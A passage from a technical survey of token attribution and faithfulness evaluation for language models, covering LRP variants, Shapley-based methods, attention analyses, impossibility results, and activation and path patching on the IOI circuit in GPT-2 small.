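Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) designed *AttnLRP* to pass relevance through the attention weights as well. Of the relevance of each product $p_{ij}v_i$, half goes to the weight and half to the value. In the example with contributions of 4 and 2, the two values get 2 and 1, and so do the two weights. The weights' relevance continues backwards through the softmax that produced them. If $s_i$ is a softmax output with relevance $R_i'$ and $z_i$ is the matching input, the rule is

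$$R_i = z_i\Big(R_i' - s_i\sum_k R_k'\Big).$$

Each $z_i$ comes from multiplying a query vector from the current position by a key vector from position $i$, and the method again splits its relevance equally between the two vectors.

The softmax rule is designed not to conserve all the relevance. Even if all its inputs are zero, a softmax over $N$ positions outputs $1/N$ for each, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. Older rules that assigned all the relevance to the inputs could divide by almost zero in the next step. In an example about the 1922 Everest expedition, two of them produced scores as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4.

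Achtibat and colleagues also tested the methods on reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly. With Mixtral 8x7B, AttnLRP's highest-scoring token was inside the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 68% for IG with 20 points and 50% for Ali and colleagues' rules. With Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP scored 94% and Ali and colleagues' rules 91%. Much of the larger gain on Mixtral probably comes from better handling of its expert layers, which Flan-T5-XL lacks. This test measures plausibility, since a model can draw on words outside the answer.

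*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a product's score is split equally between its two factors, the input scores depend on how the multiplications are grouped. Take $x_1x_2x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4. The scores are 6, 6 and 12 for a network that computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, and 12, 6 and 6 for one that computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$. IG with a zero baseline gives each input a score of 8 in both networks.

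They also compared AttnLRP with Ali and colleagues' simpler rules on BERT classifiers. The simpler rules agreed better with the effect of removing each token individually, especially when applied in the middle and later layers. Achtibat and colleagues had found the opposite on Llama 2 with a test that removes tokens cumulatively. The models and tests differ, so neither result settles whether relevance should pass through the attention weights. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions ignore the encoding of token positions and lose the relevance that belongs to it.

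### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, removes one token or passage at a time and records how much the target score falls. It needs no gradients or access to the model's internals, but it takes one forward pass for each item plus one for the full prompt. It also fails when information is redundant. If two passages contain the answer, removing either one doesn't change the target score, so both get zero.

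LIME removes random combinations of tokens from the prompt and fits a linear model that predicts the target score based on which tokens remain. It gives more weight to altered prompts that resemble the original. The fitted coefficients are the token scores. Each altered prompt takes one forward pass, and the linear model applies only to the original prompt.

SHAP uses Shapley values. Let $v(S)$ be the target score when only the tokens in $S$ remain, and let $A$ be the set of all $n$ tokens. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

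$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq A\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the average change from adding token $i$, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores the empty text 0, "not" −1, "bad" −3 and "not bad" +1. There are two orders:

| Order of adding | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---:|---:|
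| "not", then "bad" | −1 | +2 |
| "bad", then "not" | +4 | −3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +1.5 | −0.5 |

The Shapley values add up to 1, the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty text. Occlusion gives +4 to "not" and +2 to "bad", so its score for "bad" has the opposite sign to the Shapley value of −0.5. That Shapley value averages the effect of "bad" on its own and its effect after "not", so it doesn't show that the two effects differ.

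Calculating Shapley values exactly for the 16 tokens of the IOI prompt would take 65,536 runs. KernelSHAP reduces this by fitting a linear model as LIME does, with sample weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. Achtibat and colleagues used 2,000 samples per explanation for image models and left KernelSHAP out of their language-model tests because it required too much computation. For long documents, researchers often score passages instead of tokens. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a guided search to narrow down the passages, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once.

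Shapley values also treat redundancy differently from occlusion. If two passages each supply the whole answer, Shapley values give each one half, while occlusion gives both zero. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues that sharing credit overvalues repeated content and that an item should score about zero if it adds nothing to the rest of the context. Shapley values are still useful to a reader looking for evidence, who would want to see both passages, but zeros are better for finding out which one the model could do without.

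### Attention weights and the dispute over them

Heads in later layers attend to vectors that already mix several tokens, so their attention weights don't refer cleanly to words of the prompt. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace the mixing back to the input. It averages the weights over all heads in layer $l$ to get a matrix $\bar{A}_l$, adds the identity matrix $I$ for the information that stays in the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

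$$R_l = (I + \bar{A}_l)\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I.$$

If position 3 attends to position 2 with weight 0.6, and in the layer below position 2 attends to position 1 with weight 0.5, rollout multiplies the weights and adds 0.3 to token 1's influence on position 3. Rollout takes one forward pass and no backward pass, but it ignores the MLP layers and the sizes of the value vectors. It also doesn't use a target score, so its map for the IOI prompt is the same for "Mary" and "John" and can't explain why the model prefers one to the other.

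In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace questioned whether attention weights explain predictions. They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer and found that the weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that produced almost the same prediction. They argued that a classifier's attention to certain words cannot be the reason for its answer if it would give the same answer while attending to other words.

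Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that the alternative weights had been found separately for each input with the rest of the network fixed, even though the attention and the other layers had been trained together. They instead trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention, then gave both sets of weights to a simple network that processed each word separately. The ordinary weights helped this network more than the alternative ones, which suggests that they carry information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. That argument is persuasive if an explanation only has to be plausible, but it gives no reason to trust that any particular attention map is faithful.

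Both papers examined much smaller networks than current transformers, which can have over a thousand attention heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, take a middle position and show that heads differ greatly in how useful they are. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head attended to the three distances in the report, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient fitted to the measured effects of removing random parts of many training prompts. AT2 then scores a passage in a new prompt by a weighted sum of the attention it receives, without further removals. It performed about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every prompt, while averaging over heads was often inaccurate.

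### A method built for autoregressive models

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, by Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, combines attention, derivatives and masking. For a prediction at position $T$, the score of token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

- $M_i$ is a form of attention rollout that follows only paths ending at $T$ and also accounts for the sizes of the value vectors. These numbers add up to 1 over all tokens.
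- $S_i$ measures curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient itself changes as the token's embedding changes. It comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which the method samples with random vectors because the full matrix would be too large.
- $I_i$ measures how much the distribution over next tokens changes when token $i$ is masked.

The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 in the experiments. Curvature is supposed to reveal influence where the gradient is nearly zero, but the paper's example, $\log(1 + e^z)$ for very negative $z$, doesn't support this. At $z = -10$ the first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045, so curvature would miss the influence too, though the masking term could still detect it.

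HETA scored far higher than nine other methods in tests that perturb the input according to the token scores. With GPT-J on a task with distracting sentences, it reached 10.3 on one measure, while the next best method reached 2.05. Some advantage is expected because HETA's masking term measures a similar effect. In another test, the paper combines an irrelevant story with a relevant science passage and subtracts the story's share of the attribution from the passage's share. This difference can't exceed 1, because HETA's scores are never negative and the shares add up to 1, but the paper reports values of 4.25 to 5.10. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, that comparison is not good evidence for HETA.

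The table compares the costs for a prompt of $n$ tokens.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | No fixed total |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | Change in the target score from the baseline |
| LRP and AttnLRP | 1 | 1 | Target score, minus what constant terms absorb |
| Occlusion | $n + 1$ | 0 | No fixed total |
| LIME | One per sample | 0 | No fixed total |
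| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 0 | Change in the target score from an empty prompt |
| Attention rollout | 1 | 0 | A constant that doesn't depend on the output |
| AT2, once trained | 1 | 0 | No fixed total |
| HETA | At least $n + 1$ | Several per token, fewer with approximations | No fixed total |

### Finding sources and irrelevant cues

Language models often answer questions from long documents, and token or passage scores can show a reader which parts to check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to remove low-scoring parts of the context before the model answered. This improved the tested models' answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The improvement is useful evidence that the scores are informative because it doesn't depend on anyone judging whether they look sensible.

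A passage can support the answer and still get a low score. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared passage rankings before and after training a model on some of the same information. With Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 for four attribution methods, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They regard this instability as unfaithful. But if a model has already learned a fact in training, removing the passage that states it may have no effect, and a low score is then correct about the passage's influence. The score is misleading only if it is used to judge whether the passage supports the answer, for example when a system chooses citations.

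Token scores can also expose a model's reliance on an irrelevant cue. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after planting actors' names in 0.3% of the training reviews. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Accuracy fell from 84% to 54% on positive test reviews when the researchers inserted the "negative" actor, and from 70% to 33% on negative test reviews when they inserted the "positive" actor.

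They found that a few late attention heads attended strongly to the names and pushed the prediction towards the associated label. Their method, head-based token attribution, traces such heads' contributions to the label back to individual tokens. It detected the planted names, and switching off the heads involved greatly reduced the names' effect with little damage to the rest of the classification. However, the researchers knew which cue to look for. When the cue is unknown, a high score on a name is only a reason to test whether swapping the name changes the prediction. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attribution scores to guide such changes, and found models that relied too heavily on named entities and topical keywords.

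## How well token scores predict a model's behaviour

A token's score implies a prediction about how much removing that token would change the target score. For example, if the second "John" has the highest score in the IOI prompt, removing it should change the target score more than removing "store" does. Most faithfulness tests for token scores check such predictions over many prompts. They differ mainly in how much text they remove and what they replace it with.

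### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two standard measures in 2020. Comprehensiveness is how far the target score falls when the highest-scoring tokens are missing. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those tokens remain. If $f$ is the target score, $x$ the prompt and $T_k$ the set of its $k$ highest-scoring tokens, then

$$\mathrm{Comp}(k) = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(k) = f(x) - f(T_k).$$

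A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because a small drop means that the tokens suffice.

Any single choice of $k$ is arbitrary. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, therefore remove tokens one after another, average the drop over all the steps and divide by $f(x)$. They replace each removed token with a space. Suppose a text of four tokens has a target score of 4, which changes as follows:

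| Order of removal | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average drop, divided by 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest score first (comprehensiveness) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lowest score first (sufficiency) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.375 |

Reversing the ranking would swap the two results. Only the ranking of the tokens matters, so scores of 9, 2, 1 and 0 give the same results as 4, 3, 2 and 1. The results also depend on the text and the model, and they mean little without a comparison with another method or a random order.

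### Text unlike anything in training

Removing "Mary" from the IOI prompt leaves text that begins "When and John went to the store", and a language model has seen very little text like that. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that the output may then change because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because the model has lost important information. This out-of-distribution objection also led Sundararajan and colleagues to prefer axioms to experiments.

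*Robust Infidelity* (2023) found evidence for the objection in text classifiers. Masking more words moved the inputs away from the training data, and models reacted to this in different ways. Those classifiers came from masked language models, whose training at least includes mask tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, note that autoregressive models learn only to predict the next token, so corrupted prompts are out of distribution for them too.

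One remedy is to retrain the model on text with the same tokens removed, as Hooker and colleagues did for images in 2019. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) lists the drawbacks. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the result no longer describes the model people use. If the data are redundant, the new model can also learn to rely on other words, which makes a faithful ranking score poorly. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead generate fluent alternative texts, so the model always receives natural text. The test result then depends on which alternatives the generator produces.

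### Controlling how much text remains

Zhao and Shan proposed a third remedy in 2024. They rescale the token scores to lie between 0 and 1 and use each score as a probability. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding 80% of the time and has it replaced by zeros 20% of the time. To measure the effect, they compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $D_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, $D_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and $D_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they tend to go. The soft versions of the two measures are

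$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}.$$

NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026) found a serious flaw in this test, which favours methods whose scores are high on average (*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*). These methods keep more words, and a model that sees more words gives an output closer to the original. On film reviews with a Llama model, IG kept 18 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.089. Random scores kept 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than that of every real method except Huang and Chan's own.

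Huang and Chan's correction makes all methods keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each set of scores so that their average is $\pi$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$, scores of 0.25 and 0.81 become 0.5 and 0.9, which raises their average from 0.53 to 0.7. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples each, and summarise the results by the area under the curve.

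They tested three instruction-tuned models on film reviews, yes-or-no questions, questions about stories and biographies. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

| Model | Sufficiency: IG | Random | Best method | Comprehensiveness: IG | Random | Best method |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.504 | 0.427 | DeepLIFT, 0.505 | 0.864 | 0.779 | Grad-ELLM, 0.919 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.458 | 0.365 | Gradient × input, 0.467 | 0.499 | 0.499 | Grad-ELLM, 0.520 |
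| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.601 | 0.510 | Attention, 0.619 | 0.366 | 0.377 | Grad-ELLM, 0.420 |

IG clearly beat random scores on sufficiency with all three models. It had the best sufficiency of any method on the story questions with Llama 3.1 8B and on both sets of film reviews with the 70B model. Its comprehensiveness results were much less convincing. They were the same as random for Mistral and slightly worse than random for the 70B model. This suggests IG often finds some words that support the output but misses others that could also support it.

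Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan offer two explanations. The models may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or the methods may put the most important words in the wrong order. The experiment can't distinguish between them, but either would make it harder to explain an answer by highlighting five words.

Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, is Huang and Chan's own method. They chose how many layers it uses separately for each dataset and model, based on the same measures they report, so its lead may partly reflect this tuning. The comparison between IG and random scores doesn't have this problem. The correction removes only one source of error, because replacing embeddings with zeros still produces inputs unlike real text, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

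*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reported its large lead, and low or negative sufficiency for IG, on the uncorrected measures. Without knowing how many words each method kept, a reader can't tell how much of that lead comes from better token scores.

### Other comparisons on recent models

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compared IG with methods that replace whole sentences of the prompt. The models they tested solved arithmetic word problems step by step, and they scored each sentence of the prompt by its influence on the final answer. They had added distractors that read "Unrelated sentence.", so they knew which sentences should matter. Their coverage measure is the fraction of relevant sentences whose score lies within 50% of an equal share. They also ran a deletion test, replacing sentences with end-of-sequence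 tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracking the probability of the original output.

The table compares IG with two replacement methods. Sentence removal measures the drop in the output's log-probability, and context length probing measures the change in the whole next-token distribution.

| Test on word problems | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
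| Coverage (higher is better): IG | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.582 |
| Coverage: sentence removal | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| Coverage: context length probing | 0.411 | 0.441 | 0.368 | 0.423 |
| Deletion (lower is better): IG | 0.257 | 0.429 | 0.310 | 0.204 |
| Deletion: sentence removal | 0.289 | 0.285 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| Deletion: context length probing | 0.233 | 0.238 | 0.224 | 0.161 |

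IG had the best coverage for three of the four models, but context length probing beat it in every deletion test. The replacement methods have an advantage in these tests because they calculate their scores with the same end-of-sequence tokens that the deletion test inserts. IG's poor coverage on Llama 3 8B is harder to explain, and it shows the risk of generalising from one model to a larger one of the same family.

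All the scores above count only the prompt's direct influence on the final answer. When a model reasons in steps, much of the influence passes through the text it has already written. Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, adds this indirect influence by multiplying the scores along each route. If an earlier step receives 0.6 of the credit for the answer, and a prompt sentence receives 0.5 of the credit for that step, the sentence gains 0.3. CAGE improved every deletion result for every scoring method. On Llama 3 3B, where lower is better, sentence removal fell from 0.289 to 0.213 and overtook IG, which fell from 0.257 to 0.229. The ranking of the methods therefore depends partly on how a researcher combines the scores of separate generated tokens.

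LRP has done well in most recent comparisons. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which language models failed on realistic benchmarks. In its perturbation test, AttnLRP performed about as well as the simpler rules of Ali and colleagues, and both did better than the plain gradient. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested biological models, including two built on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia, by masking genes in order of their scores. LRP was more faithful than IG, gradient × input and attention rollout on every architecture, though a list of genes differs a good deal from ordinary prose. Edin and colleagues reported that GIM, a modified form of backpropagation, did better than both IG and LRP.

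These results don't justify ranking LRP above IG for every purpose. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found IG slightly ahead of AttnLRP on average when scoring internal components instead of tokens. Liu and colleagues concluded from their measurements along the IG path that IG performs poorly on large language models, but that conclusion is too general given how well IG did on sufficiency in Huang and Chan's study and on coverage of the word problems. IG's results vary a lot between models and tests, and it is slow. In Huang and Chan's study, IG with 16 steps took 6.5 seconds per film review on Llama 3.1 8B, ten times as long as gradient × input, which did about equally well.

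### An impossibility theorem

A method that succeeds on many models may still fail on the next. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a user who knows little about a model may be unable to safely conclude anything from IG or SHAP scores about how the model behaves near a given input.

They treat the question as a hypothesis test. All inputs except one stay fixed, and that one varies within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value. The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the output, for example that it rises as the input rises or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and decides by some rule, which may involve chance. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

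- Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, in the worst case over all such models.
- Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true, again in the worst case.

A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. Always rejecting the first hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the scores, so a useful rule needs a sum above 1.

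The theorem assumes that the attribution method satisfies completeness. It also assumes a form of linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP meet both conditions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, as a zero vector usually does. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviours in question with simple piecewise linear functions further away. Ordinary ReLU networks can do this. Under these assumptions, every rule satisfies

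$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

which is no better than random guessing.

A small example shows why. Take an input of 2, a baseline of 0 and two possible models:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad g(x) = 2x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

$f$ and $g$ are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness $x$ gets a score of 1 in both. But near 2, $f$ rises with $x$ while $g$ falls, and a user who sees only the score can't tell which model it came from. The proof extends this example to any pair of local behaviours by keeping each model unchanged near the input and adjusting it further away until the scores match. Linearity then extends the argument to models with many inputs.

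The plain gradient distinguishes these two models, because it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to an input if the neighbourhood is small enough. This reverses the usual argument for IG. Averaging over the path helps to account for the whole change from the baseline, but it also includes the model's behaviour far from the prompt.

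Scores can also mislead outside the worst case. For simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$ with a randomly chosen $a$, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, under a condition on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small networks, none of them language models, on five tabular and three image datasets. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images.

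They also prove that a direct method works. To find out whether an input matters locally, a user can run the model on $n$ random values from the neighbourhood and look for a large enough change in the output. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the input, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change of interest, this test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

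With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92% for one input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten such inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%.

The theorem shows that IG and SHAP scores come with no guarantee unless the user knows something more about the model. On a linear model, for example, they give the right answer. The theorem doesn't rule out that training produces networks on which the scores are informative. Nguyen's removal tests on OLMoE, in which IG usually beat a random order, suggest that this sometimes happens.

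The result covers questions about small changes around the current input, so it doesn't show that these methods fail at every task. Most questions about prompts involve larger changes. Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave", for example, moves an embedding a long way in one step. With the counterfactual prompt as the baseline, IG measures the effect of that change exactly, but so does running the model on both prompts. This supports Bilodeau and colleagues' practical advice to define the task first and then query the model directly where possible.

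### Random weights and conflicting rankings

Some failures can be detected without removing tokens. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still recommends. The first replaces a model's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer. The second trains the model on shuffled labels. In both cases the attribution scores should change substantially, because the model has changed. Scores that don't change can't be explaining what the model learned.

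The best-known results of these checks are old and come from image models. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two early ways of drawing heat maps, failed the first check. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) later found that methods based on removing inputs passed it on image and tabular models. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) warns that a method can fail for other reasons, such as the choice of task or discarding the signs of the scores. Results from small image networks are poor evidence about token scores in a language model, where these checks have played a much smaller part. Passing would be weak evidence for a method in any case, since one that returned random numbers would pass both checks.

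Disagreement between two methods is easier to find. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a form of IG to judge whether a Llama model's written explanations relied on the same input words as its answers. It used each method to rank five sampled explanations for each of 10,880 commonsense questions. The two rankings had the same top explanation only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would agree at about the same rates, though the paper describes the result as moderate agreement. Training a model to score well under one method also brought little improvement under the other.

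LIME and IG compare the prompt with different references, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful to the model, either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, IG and gradient × input with the effects of intervening directly on learned features instead of tokens. Methods that agreed with one another were no more likely to agree with the measured effects, so taking a vote among several attribution methods can't replace an intervention.

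Rankings can also conflict because the models differ. If two inputs carry almost the same information, equally accurate models may rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if a ranking must place one of these inputs higher, it cannot both match what each model relies on and stay the same across models. A token's rank may therefore change after retraining because the model now relies on different inputs.

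### Faithfulness as agreement and validity

The different tests reflect different ideas of what a faithful score should predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, proposes a definition with two conditions. The user first chooses a set of interventions, such as masking any one token, and a tolerance $\xi$. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of each intervention within that tolerance:

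$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the measured change in the output's logit and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change that the scores imply. Validity requires that the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs.

Agreement is stricter than comprehensiveness, which depends only on how the scores rank the tokens. If removing a token that scores 2 lowers the logit by 0.5, the score is off by 1.5, even though the ranking may still be correct. Validity incorporates the out-of-distribution objection into the definition.

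According to Guide Labs, gradient methods fail the first condition and perturbation methods fail the second. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while users usually want to know what happens when a word is removed. Perturbation methods make that larger change by inserting zeros, random tokens or masks that the model never learned to interpret.

The criticism of gradients applies more to the plain gradient than to IG, which tracks how the output changes along the whole path to the baseline. But IG can also fail on agreement. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, IG gives $x_2$ a score of 0, although setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output by 1. The artificial points on IG's path are also a problem for validity.

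The objection that perturbation produces text unlike a model's training data applies to blank vectors and arbitrary masks, but not to fluent replacements such as "Mary gave" for "John gave". Guide Labs has an interest in the broader claim because it builds the alternative it recommends, a diffusion model called Steerling-8B that learns to handle masked tokens throughout its training. For an ordinary autoregressive model, natural counterfactuals satisfy validity without retraining, as long as someone can write a suitable replacement.

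## How interventions trace a behaviour through components

Researchers use activation patching to look for the parts of the network responsible for the model's different answers to the "John gave" and "Mary gave" versions of the IOI prompt. They run the model on one version and replace the activations of one component at a time with those from the other version. Running the model on both versions without patching doesn't reveal which parts are responsible.

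### Swapping one head's output

For a single attention head in GPT-2 small, the procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the counterfactual input, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a bottle of milk to", and save the head's output at every position.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved vectors. The later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream. Record the new logit difference.

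The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that every saved vector has a matching position. Let $m(x)$ be the target score on the original prompt $x$, and let $x'$ be the counterfactual input. The indirect effect of head $h$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}_h = m\big(x;\; h \leftarrow h(x')\big) - m(x),$$

where the arrow means that the head's output on $x'$ replaces its output on $x$. The name comes from the statistics of causal mediation. It refers to the part of the prompt's effect that passes through this one head.

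Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the original prompt, −3.5 on the counterfactual prompt and 2.1 after the swap. The indirect effect is −1.4, or 20% of the full change of −7. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) report effects as shares of this kind, where 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it had the same effect as changing the whole prompt. Testing all 144 heads takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts, and researchers average the results over many pairs.

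### Ablations and the direction of the swap

Patching with a counterfactual activation is one of several ways to remove a head's contribution. The table compares it with the two common alternatives.

| Replacement for the head's output | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros (zero ablation) | Everything the head adds | Later components may rely on the head's usual average output |
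| Average over a set of prompts (mean ablation) | Whatever varies between those prompts | The average may be unlike any activation the head produces |
| Output on a counterfactual input (counterfactual ablation) | Whatever differs between the two prompts | It misses anything the two prompts have in common |

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results on IOI, so they used average activations instead. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers during training, keeps zero ablation for when there is no matched prompt.

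*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends counterfactual activations for most purposes because they allow precise experiments. For example, patching between the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people. It won't find components that only represent that the answer is a country, because the model uses those equally for both prompts.

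A researcher can also copy activations in the other direction, from the original prompt into a run on the counterfactual one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and call the procedure described above noising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The results can differ a great deal. Suppose component C produces the answer from two earlier components, A and B, and either needs both of them (AND) or needs only one (OR):

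| How C depends on A and B | Components that noising finds | Components that denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | A, B and C | C only |
| A OR B | C only | A, B and C |

In the AND case, restoring A alone does not restore C because B still has its counterfactual value. In the OR case, corrupting A alone does not disrupt C because B is still enough to activate it.

Denoising can also appear to restore the model's behaviour when the patch has only damaged the model. On the "Mary gave" prompt, the logit difference is about −3.5, in favour of "John". A patch that disrupts the network enough to make the two names equally likely moves the difference to 0, which looks like half of a full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest also checking each name's logit separately.

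### Path patching

Activation patching measures a head's total effect, including its effects through later heads. It can't distinguish between two common arrangements, one where head A influences the output only through head B and one where A influences the output directly while B amplifies the signal, because patching either head changes the logit difference in both cases.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates the two cases by testing one route from a sending head to a receiver. The receiver can be the final logits or one input of a later head, such as its query vector, which helps to set the head's attention weights. The procedure is as follows:

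1. Run the model on the original and counterfactual prompts and save all activations from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's counterfactual output, but hold every other head at its original output. Save the value that now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with that saved value. Everything after the receiver computes normally.

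Because the other heads stay fixed in the second step, the sender's change can reach the receiver only along the residual stream or through MLP layers. The logit difference in the last run therefore measures the effect of that route alone. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of routes. A researcher lists the routes thought to matter, gives them the original input, and gives every other route the counterfactual input. If the list is right, the output should stay the same.

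### The circuit that produces "Mary"

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits, using their three-name prompts as counterfactuals. They grouped the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
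| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is repeated and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
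| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Final "to" | One or both names | Replace the name movers if those are removed |

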